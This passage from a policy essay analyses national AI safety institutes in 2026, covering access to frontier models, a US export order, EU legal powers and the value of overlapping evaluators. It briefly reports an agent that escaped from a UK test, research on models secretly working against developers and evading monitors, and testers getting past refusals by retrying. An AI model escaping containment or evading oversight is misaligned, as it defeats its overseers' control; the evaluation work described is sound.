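Germany's plan for a national institute has since tested the advice to specialise. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal decision to create it to 8 June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the industry association Bitkom wants it to follow the British model as closely as possible, with internationally known specialists, pay outside the normal public scales and secure infrastructure. A new body can't copy most of these, and the first two would put Germany in direct competition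 with London for staff. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also cited the British institute as a model and wants world-class experts who can quickly test new models such as Mythos. Germany is in the EU, whose AI Office already tests models for the whole union, so a regional body has not removed the wish for a national one.

The German plan does avoid one kind of overlap, because the institute will begin as a virtual organisation that uses the staff and structures of the national cybersecurity agency and the federal network regulator, as dpa-AFX reports in *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. It will look for a site later, and Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken all want to host it. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, considers the choice of city far less important than the institute's mandate,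 its relationship with other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. Those questions are still open, so Germany could still choose a speciality.

Redundancy adds a line of defence only when the bodies involved are above the credibility threshold. The criticism of overlap applies mainly to general tests of frontier models, which are only part of what most of these bodies do.

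### What small bodies buy besides frontier tests

A model's ability to break into a computer network is the same whether testers are in London or Berlin. Its ability to give safe medical advice in Hindi or Swahili is a separate question that a British body has little reason to study. Even a small body can add to what the world knows by doing this kind of work, and it usually needs no secure facility or early access because it can test released models.

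Rudra Chaudhuri writes in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that no Indian organisation is dedicated to independently testing the models that companies release to Indian users. He wants an institute to check whether these models are safe and work well in Indian languages and settings, test AI systems that the armed forces may use, and give Indian officials evidence for international talks on standards. A foreign body's report would not replace this work, because an officer deciding whether to trust a targeting system can't easily ask a foreign government to test it.

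*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single institute for the whole continent. It would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region, develop policies to reduce them and train people. Sharing an institute would spread one fixed cost over many countries that might not be able to pay it alone, and the tests would still reflect African languages and conditions.

Several members of the Network have always done more than test for dangerous abilities. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists content assurance, which means being open about where and how AI generated content, among the Singaporean centre's tasks. The French centre develops new tests, provides infrastructure for running them and organises regular evaluation campaigns. The German institute will also look at ordinary product safety, such as whether a model suggests a horror film to someone who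 asked for a children's one, an example given by dpa-AFX. Testing for that is cheap, but every extra duty takes time from a small staff.

Advice to ministers is also hard to get from abroad. A minister deciding whether banks should prepare for a new model needs someone who can read the British report, knows the country's own banks and is available that evening. Ten interpreting bodies would cost about $60 million a year, and much of their work would differ from country to country. They would also add to the supply of experts, because their staff could take their experience to regulators, companies or a larger evaluation body.

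Governments shouldn't credit a new body with all of this, because some of the work would have happened anyway. Universities already build tests in local languages, and cybersecurity agencies already advise ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link 12,500 jobs in Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers, to the ecosystem that grew up around AISI and the Bletchley summit. But some of the firms they name, such as Faculty, are older than the institute. Governments should also credit a body only from when it starts work, which can be long after it is announced. India announced its institute in January 2025 and advertised for a director in May 2026, and in autumn 2026 Chaudhuri was still calling for it to start operating.

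## Do small bodies get worse access from AI companies?

Most governments have no right to test a model before its release, so a company can choose its outside testers. Its choice depends on what each tester can offer in return and, since June 2026, on what the US government allows.

### What each side brings to a voluntary deal

An evaluation body can offer a company legal cover, goodwill and findings that help it fix weaknesses before a release. A government team can also keep dangerous results secret, and its ties with intelligence services may give it information about attackers that the company lacks.

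Legal cover means evidence of care that a company can show to a court, a regulator or the public. Anthropic used such evidence in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company defended Fable's safeguards by citing thousands of hours of attacks on them before launch by groups including the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff. Finally, goodwill matters to any company that wants public contracts, permission to build data centres or lenient rules.

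The company controls the model and decides when testers get access, whether they have two days or six weeks, and how much they see. The British government can't overrule these decisions because, as Farrell points out, it relies entirely on the companies' goodwill.

The company's net gain from admitting a tester is roughly

net gain = (q × L) + G − K − (r × D)

q is the chance that the tester finds a serious flaw that everyone else has missed, and L is the value to the company of learning about that flaw before release. G is the value of goodwill and legal cover. K is the cost of serving the tester, mostly engineers' time. The last term is r, the chance of a leak or accident, times D, the damage it would do.

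A larger body has a higher q, because it has more specialists and can make more attempts. But K is much the same for a team of eight as for a team of 80, and r may be higher for the small team, which can't afford as many security staff. The table shows the effect with invented figures, in which the small body is a fifth as likely as the large one to find something new and either government's goodwill is worth $0.1 million to the company.

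| Depth of access | Cost and risk to the company | Value of large body's findings | Net gain, large body | Value of small body's findings | Net gain, small body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to the ordinary model | $0.2m | $0.6m | $0.5m | $0.12m | $0.02m |
| Also a version with fewer safeguards | $0.5m | $1m | $0.6m | $0.2m | −$0.2m |
| Also the model's internals and the staff who built it | $1.5m | $1.3m | −$0.1m | $0.26m | −$1.14m |

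The company's best option is to give the large body early access and a version of its model with fewer safeguards. For the small body, only the shallowest access is worth the company's trouble, and the benefit is so slight that the small body would get nothing if the engineers were busy that month.

A body's findings are also less useful to a company if someone else has already tested the model. Suppose a large body has a 50% chance of catching a given flaw and a small one has a 10% chance. If they miss flaws independently and the small body goes second, there is only a 5% chance that it catches the flaw after the large one missed it. Companies therefore have a reason to start with the best testers and stop after a few.

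A small body can get good access if its staff know something rare, such as how a particular country's power grid works, because then q is high. A government with a large market or valuable contracts also offers a high G, even if it employs few testers, and several small countries could raise their G by bargaining through a shared body. Small bodies probably still get less access on average.

### Who got to test Claude Mythos

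Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but kept it from the public because it might enable cyber-attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the company gave the model to 12 large American technology companies and 40 other organisations it did not name. UK AISI also tested it and published its results within six days of the announcement. Two days later, Farrell reports, the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the danger.

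The rest of Europe had far less information about the model. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials Politico spoke to, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. Those talks gave the BSI some understanding of how the model worked, but it could not test the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to comment, and the European Commission did not say whether its AI Office had access.

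In May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that officials had held four to five meetings with Anthropic and could not yet speculate about access. OpenAI had meanwhile offered its own model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission may therefore never have made a formal request that Anthropic could refuse.

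By 10 September, ENISA was testing a later model, Mythos 5, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. It already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only for approved American organisations, so ENISA was a version behind.

| 2026 | UK AISI | EU and German bodies |
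|---|---|---|
| April | Tests Mythos Preview, publishes within six days | BSI has talks but no access |
| May | Still the only European body to have tested Mythos Preview | Commission has held four to five meetings without access; OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 Cyber |
| June | Attacks Fable 5's safeguards before launch, then loses access under the US order | The order covers them too |
| September | Has tested GPT-6 Astra before release; no access to Mythos 5.1 | ENISA tests Mythos 5; no access to Mythos 5.1 |

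### What the June order did to allied testers

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

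The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, though the order covered only foreigners, because customers of many nationalities share the same cloud service and checking each user's citizenship was impractical. By several accounts, the order was the first American export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

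Anthropic's statement mentions no exception for allied governments. UK AISI staff had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but going by the order's wording, the institute lost access like any other foreign customer. It could still test Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover. The former Trump adviser Dean Ball called the decision baffling. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) noted that many close allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

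American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. In late June the US government let Anthropic supply it to about 100 organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the whole order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, and the company began restoring access the next day. Allied testers had been without the models for nearly three weeks. UK AISI must have had Mythos 5 again by 28 July, because the agent that escaped from one of its tests ran on that model.

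The order applied equally to a British institute with £66 million a year and to an agency with two interested employees. The bargaining formula describes a deal between a tester and a company, so it doesn't cover a case like this one, where a government prohibited the deal. In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

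### Size, reputation, alliance or nationality?

Access in April was consistent with size. The British institute, which has the most technical staff, got the model, while the AI Office and BSI did not. But ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that in September Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, while comparable American organisations got access. ITPro does not name those organisations, but size is unlikely to have been the reason, since the American centre, CAISI, is much smaller than the British institute.

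Technical reputation is hard to separate from size, because the same British money paid for both. The Decoder puts more weight on skill. It sees Anthropic as willing to cooperate, since the company had signed the EU's code of practice, and says the problem was that Europe had no counterpart able to work at the same technical level. That may well be true of April, but it can't explain September, because the British institute was as skilled as before.

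Alliance with the United States does not explain the difference between Britain and Germany in April, since both are allies, and it gave no protection in June. But it may have helped in the autumn. Late in September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official's reason, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, was "Because they're American companies". By 12 October the White House had reversed the request after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. A country with weaker ties to Washington might have waited longer.

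Nationality best explains who had access in June and September. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones and had Mythos 5.1 when nobody abroad did. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access. Anthropic declined to comment on its reasons. Some British officials already suspected an American request but had no confirmation.

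The companies also made different choices about access. OpenAI offered the Commission a model while Anthropic was still in talks with it, and gave UK AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic was leaving UK AISI out. The size of the testers can't explain these differences, because each comparison involves the same tester. The White House official claimed that US policy was to review every new frontier model first, so the American tests of Astra may have finished earlier. OpenAI may also have cared more than Anthropic about goodwill in Europe.

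Size and reputation probably decide which foreign bodies get access first when Washington has no objection, and nationality probably decides the outcome when it does. The evidence is a handful of decisions, mostly by one company, so neither claim is certain. If the British institute got Mythos 5.1 only in October, it lacked Anthropic's newest model for about two of the six months after the April announcement. Doubling the institute's budget would not have shortened that time.

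Narayan confirmed on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he was cautious about how long this would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### What European law can compel

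Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to use legal powers instead of bargaining. Christoph sets out these powers article by article.

| Article of the AI Act | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Require a company to hand over technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on its models |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to it, including source code |
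| 93 | Require a company to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, although Article 101 of the Act lists both refusals under the 3% ceiling. Even under the lower ceiling, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €100 million. If it thought there was only a 2% chance of such a fine, refusing would cost it €2 million on average. That is more than it would lose by giving a small body the deepest access (the bottom row of the earlier table), so the size of the testing team would no longer affect its decision.

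But the law works more slowly than a voluntary deal. The office can use Article 92 only when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or when its scientific panel issues a formal alert about a serious risk. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before asking for access. The office might not have sent its first request by the time UK AISI published its Mythos Preview results.

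The law may also not cover a model that a company keeps off the European market. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the AI Act, told Politico in April that this was why the EU had been sidelined over Mythos Preview. Under EU guidelines, however, a model used only internally counts as being on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. Farrell argues that the Act also covers models still in training if the company plans to sell them in the EU. But companies do not need approval to release a general-purpose model, so they can launch one before the office has finished looking at it.

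European law can replace bargaining power over a company, but it can't override the company's home government, so a second order like the one in June would be a harder test. An American company would then face either a European fine for withholding a model or an American penalty for sharing it, unless it withdrew the model from the EU.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or compulsory evaluation by early December, though it could have requested documents without announcing it. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, and the threat of using them may have helped. But Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and negotiations had begun months earlier. ENISA also does not hold these powers itself.

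A slow start would fit the Commission's record. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, it opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks opening those cases was enough to make platforms take the law more seriously. He also notes that companies that signed the code of practice, including Anthropic and OpenAI, can expect fewer requests for information than those that did not, such as Meta.

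### Whether the EU's staff could use the access

If about 25 of the roughly 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit are technical, they have about 1,075 working weeks a year, at 43 each. A full evaluation takes about 96 person-weeks, using the earlier estimate of 24 for each of four areas. The team could therefore test 11 models a year if it did nothing else, about as many as UK AISI. If only a third of its time were free for testing, it could test three or four.

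Outside experts could help. The Commission's €9 million tender for model evaluations would pay for about two dozen cyber evaluations at the earlier high estimate of $380,000 each, if all the money went to running tests. However, the contractors would need their own secure systems, and the office would still need staff who could judge their work. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a powerful model if it got one, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

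Access may also be worse when the law compels it. A company that wants a tester to succeed explains which tools work best with its model and which settings to avoid, while one that is forced to give access can do the minimum. This hurts small teams more, because they are less able to work out the rest themselves.

### The American agreements

The American centre's access is also voluntary on paper. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not know what the companies had agreed to provide, or how early.

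On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" but which has no formal enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, third-party auditors, and an independent board committee to see that problems get fixed. The auditors check the company's controls, which is different from government staff testing the model.

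Yet the US government can put pressure on these companies in a way no other government can. It could place an export control on the newest model of a company that refused the American centre access, as it did to Anthropic in June for other reasons. The centre can therefore expect access despite its small budget and frequent changes of leader. Collin Burns, who was director for only days in April, lost the job over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Such ties normally help a tester win a company's trust.

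The American example shows that a small body can have good access when AI companies fear its government. Other governments can copy little of this, because most countries have no frontier companies of their own.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can get deeper access than a visiting government team usually does. They are outside experts who have access like an employee's to a company's internal models, systems, documents and staff over an extended period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

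According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations. Depending on what an evaluation needs, the assessors can get access to versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice |
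| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in two separate assessments |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment after training |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults and improve alignment |

These agreements are evidence against the idea that larger bodies get better access. METR has only a few dozen people, yet it will see parts of OpenAI that a government body with several times its staff may never see. Nationality also mattered less here, since Apollo is British and will have some models that the public can't yet use. All four have a high q in the bargaining formula because each is expert in a narrow question. None of them is a regulator, so a company takes less legal risk by showing them its problems.

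The same arrangement gives OpenAI considerable control. It chose the evaluators, agreed on their questions and decides what each engagement requires. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. A government that relied on these reports would learn about the risks OpenAI and the evaluators had agreed to examine, but it could not send in its own cyber specialists the day a new danger appeared.

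A small government body could try to shape the terms on which evaluators work inside AI companies instead of seeking a place there for its own staff. On 27 November the European Commission invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, and its list of questions covers most of what the companies now decide for themselves. The Commission asks what access evaluators need, whether they should stay continuously or come at intervals, and who settles disputes about widening an investigation. It also asks whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade evaluators, and whether individual evaluators should rotate so that they do not grow too close to the company.

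The questions about publication may matter most to governments that will never get access to the models. The Commission wants views on when a company may delay a report or cut material from it, how long a delay may last, and whether the report must show what is missing and whether the omission affects the conclusions. An office of 40 people could write and enforce such rules for every company that sells in Europe, in far fewer person-weeks than testing the models would take.

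## What is gained by having several bodies?

Every extra evaluation body costs money, competes for the same few specialists and takes up companies' time. In return, testing can continue when one government disrupts its own body, a second team can catch the first team's mistakes, and countries can get tests that suit their own languages and priorities. Events in the United States in 2026 tested the value of this continuity.

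### The American centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the American centre, then named CAISI, in April, and the White House removed him four days later. His successor, Chris Fall, had been a science official in the first Trump administration and resigned in July after three months. A department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the outset (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, NIST, then also became the centre's acting head, and it still had no permanent leader in November. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports two changes of leadership in three months, not counting Burns's arrival.

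In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the president's new order on model testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. White House officials had also had the centre's announcement of its testing agreements removed in May. A national-security memo from early June left the centre out of its section on AI threats.

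The halt was less complete than later press accounts suggest. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, examined another Chinese model. By mid-November NIST also listed guidance from the renamed centre on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The public does seem to have lost the centre's assessments of new American models, which is a serious gap because American companies make the most capable ones.

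The centre's change of name in the autumn probably did little harm to testing, but it may confuse foreign officials about what the centre tests. Scientists already use "super intelligence" to mean AI that surpasses people at every mental task (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

The centre's chain of command changed along with its name. On 12 October the Singaporean broadcaster CNA carried a report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, whose secretary had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's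 officials to report to it informally.

Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Its defenders expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both may be right. The centre's tests had little influence on the June export controls, and officials closer to the president might have more. But outsiders would find it harder to trust findings that had passed through the White House, even if the testing was excellent.

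### What other bodies went on publishing

UK AISI published reports regularly. In July it compared the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models, and the Network, to which it belongs, published guidance on automated testing. In October UK AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

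On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it had built. The test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. Both models carried out original security research on their own, which the institute had not seen before, so it treats the result as a minimum estimate of what they can do. The public learned about this large jump in American models' abilities from a British government body, while the American centre was saying little about the models.

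One body did most of this work. The EU's AI Office had legal powers from August but does not appear to have published a test of a frontier model by December, and the small institutes did not have the budgets to replace American testing. Washington could also restrict the British institute's work. The export-control order cut off the institute's access to two models in the same month that officials told the American centre to stop publishing. British reports continued partly because Washington reversed both that order and its September request to keep new models from the institute.

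### When two teams test the same model

The best comparison of two bodies' results concerns GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. The American centre tested it with a collection of benchmarks and combined the results on one scale, using a method inspired by item response theory. Exam designers use this theory to estimate a student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, on the centre's scale,

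odds of solving a task = 10^((A − d)/400)

A is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. The model solves the task half the time when A equals d, and 91% of the time (odds of ten to one) when A is 400 points higher. The method lets testers compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks.

The British institute, AISI, used its own tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also gave each model ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens. The two bodies also separately tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

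| Model | American centre's result | British institute's result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber abilities similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.6 on short tasks; similar to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier, on The Last Ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the frontier overall | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier, on short cyber tasks; weaker than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier, on The Last Ones |

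The two bodies agree about GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but the American summary lacks the British institute's test on a simulated network, The Last Ones. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of that test and then stalled. An official with only the American result would have thought the model was four months behind at every kind of cyber-attack. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has fewer networks. It also could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

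The American and British results on DeepSeek V4 Pro are closer than they look. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is for general capability, whereas the British headline of four to seven months covers only cyber. The British network result also fits the American figure. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not the strongest cyber model of its day, so it is more than seven months behind the frontier on that test. Neither the British headline nor the American figure alone shows that the model lagged this far on the network test but was much closer to the frontier on short cyber tasks.

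Both bodies also found that safeguards did little to prevent misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits, and the British testers got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by retrying a few times. CAISI also covered subjects that the British study left out. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

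These checks were not fully independent. The two bodies have agreed to share research and testing, and CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 also uses results that Z.ai reported itself. The two bodies ran the Kimi K3 study together, so it isn't a check of one by the other. Still, they reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's short-task abilities using different tasks and different scoring, so a quirk of either suite is unlikely to have produced it.

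Neither case shows one body catching an outright mistake by the other. Transformer concludes that the British institute routinely finds vulnerabilities other government agencies overlook, but its evidence, the two companies' system cards, supports the claim only weakly.

A second team is most useful when its methods differ from the first team's. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may conclude that the agent succeeded, while one who reads every step may find a serious mistake. Two teams that checked only the booking would both miss that mistake.

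Two teams can also estimate how much they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a model's safeguards, another finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it finds half of all flaws, its 10 imply a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16 different ones, so about 4 remain. In general,

estimated total = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number they have in common. Ecologists count animals in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

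The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams start with the obvious attacks, their lists of flaws overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Something like this may have happened with Fable 5, since within days of its release the US government was worried about a way around its safeguards, despite all the attacks on them before launch. One body could split its staff into two teams, but they would share tools, training and a manager.

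### Fit with each country

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore studied how many countries the world should have in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). A large country spreads the fixed cost of government over many taxpayers, but its people differ more in what they want, so its government suits more of them badly. In their model, people are spread evenly along a line, each government sits in the middle of its country, and people lose more the further they are from their government. Splitting the line into N equal countries divides the average distance by N and multiplies the total fixed cost by N.

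The same reasoning applies to evaluation bodies. If D is the yearly loss from having a single body serve every country, and F is the yearly fixed cost of one body, then

total cost = D/N + F × N

This is lowest when N = √(D/F). Nobody has measured D, but suppose it were $400 million a year. At the $38 million fixed cost of a body that tests for four kinds of danger, the best number of bodies would be about three. At the $6 million cost of a body that only interprets other people's results, it would be about eight. Because of the square root, differences between countries would have to be four times as large to justify twice as many bodies.

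Alesina and Spolaore also found that voting on borders produces more countries than is efficient, because people at the edge of a large country would rather break away and nobody compensates them for staying. Governments probably also set up too many evaluation bodies when each decides alone, because a minister counts the benefits of a national body but not its costs to other countries, such as higher pay for scarce specialists.

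Governments that share a body lose a lot on tests in local languages and little on cyber tests, but even in cyber testing they ask different questions. The American centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones. The British institute wanted to know how long defenders have before today's strongest abilities become available without safeguards. It also estimated what an attacker would pay. One full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

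Governments also differ in which bodies they trust. According to NIST, the American centre's duties include working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A German or Indian official who reads its assessment of an American or Chinese model has good reason to want a second one from another country. A matching British result helps, although Britain isn't neutral either, because it depends on American companies for access to their models.

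### Landau's case for overlap

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlap between government agencies, which administrative reformers have long treated as waste, can make a government more reliable than any of its agencies. He borrowed the argument from engineering. If an organisation works only when every part works, each extra part makes it less reliable. Three parts that each work 90% of the time all work together only 73% of the time. But if two parts can each do the whole job, the job goes undone only when both fail, which happens 1% of the time if each works 90% of the time. Landau saw the American constitution as an example, with its two chambers, its separate courts and its state governments alongside the federal one.

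Landau set two conditions for overlap to be useful. The parts must fail independently, because a second brake does not help if the same leak disables both. One part must also be able to take over the work of another that fails. He accepted that some overlap is waste and thought the task was to tell it apart from the useful kind.

Evaluation bodies meet these conditions only in part. The British institute could do much of the American centre's public work in 2026 only because it already had the staff and the tests. The bodies are weaker on independence, because nearly all of them test models from the same few American companies, which need the American government's goodwill. Sharing software also makes them less independent, since an error in Inspect's scoring could mislead every body that uses it at once. Independent evaluation firms don't solve the problem, because, as the Associated Press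 notes, the companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations.

Overlap also has two drawbacks that the engineering analogy leaves out. If governments act whenever any one body raises an alarm, false alarms become more frequent. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each body, the chance of at least one is about 10% for two bodies and 14% for three. A finance ministry may also cut its own body's budget because another country's reports are free. If Washington and London had both reasoned this way, adding the second body would have weakened the first.

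### What a second and a third body add

Suppose that each body has a probability p of failing in a given year. Failing here means that it produces no credible finding about a dangerous model because its government has cut or silenced it, it can't get access, or its tests are poor. A share β of these failures hits every body at once, as an American ban on foreign access would hit every body outside the United States. The rest are independent. The chance that all k bodies fail is then about

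βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

The term βp is the chance of a shared failure, which adding more bodies does not reduce. The other term is the chance that all k bodies fail separately in the same year. The next table uses p = 0.2 and four values of β, all chosen for illustration. One of the three largest bodies lost much of its public voice in 2026, which is compatible with a failure rate of 20% a year but also with much higher or lower rates.

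| Share of failures that hit all bodies (β) | One body | Two bodies | Three bodies | Ten bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | Almost 0 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% | 10.1% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 15.3% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the gain comes from the second body. With β at 0.25, ten bodies could at best cut the risk from 20% to 5%, and the second alone provides 85% of that reduction. The third removes another 1.9 percentage points, and the other seven together remove about 0.3. A full body costs $58 million a year, so the second costs about $4.5 million a year for each percentage point of risk it removes, and the third about $30 million.

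Reducing the weaknesses that two bodies share can lower risk as much as adding a third body. If β fell from 0.25 to 0.1, the risk with two bodies would be 5.2%, slightly lower than with three bodies at the original value. A government could lower β by getting a legal right of access that does not depend on a company's goodwill, or by writing some of its own tests instead of using the same suite as everyone else. Neither would help much against an American export ban, so part of β is outside other governments' control.

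A third body is worth more when the danger is that a body gives a wrong answer rather than none. If two bodies disagree about whether a model can take over a network, a minister knows that one of them is wrong but not which. If we use the same numbers and treat every failure as a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, two bodies would disagree roughly a quarter of the time. A third body could break the tie, and the majority would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 80% for a single body. But two bodies that disagree can exchange transcripts and rerun the disputed test, which costs far less than maintaining a third body all year.

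The formula also assumes that every body is equally good and does its own work. The next table keeps the first body's β at 0.25 and changes only the second body.

| Second body | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Credible, with its own tests and access | 7.3% |
| Credible, but half the time unable to work without the first body's tests or data | 13.6% |
| Too small, with a usable finding in only one year in ten | 18.5% |
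| Only repeats the first body's results | 20% |

A body below the credibility threshold lowers the risk by 1.5 points, about an eighth as much as a credible one does. A body that only repeats another's results does not lower it further, however many countries set one up. It can still advise its ministers well on those results. But in June 2026, while the British institute was locked out of Fable 5, a body that relied on British reports would have had no new findings on that model to explain.

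## Can small bodies share the work instead?

Most governments can't afford $58 million a year to test frontier models for four kinds of danger, and a small body that only repeats another body's results adds no protection. Governments could instead test models together, divide the subjects among themselves, rely on one country's results, fund a joint institution or hire private firms. The table gives estimated costs for four countries that want the same 12 models a year tested for all four dangers, using the earlier illustrative budgets.

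| Arrangement | Who does what | Total per year |
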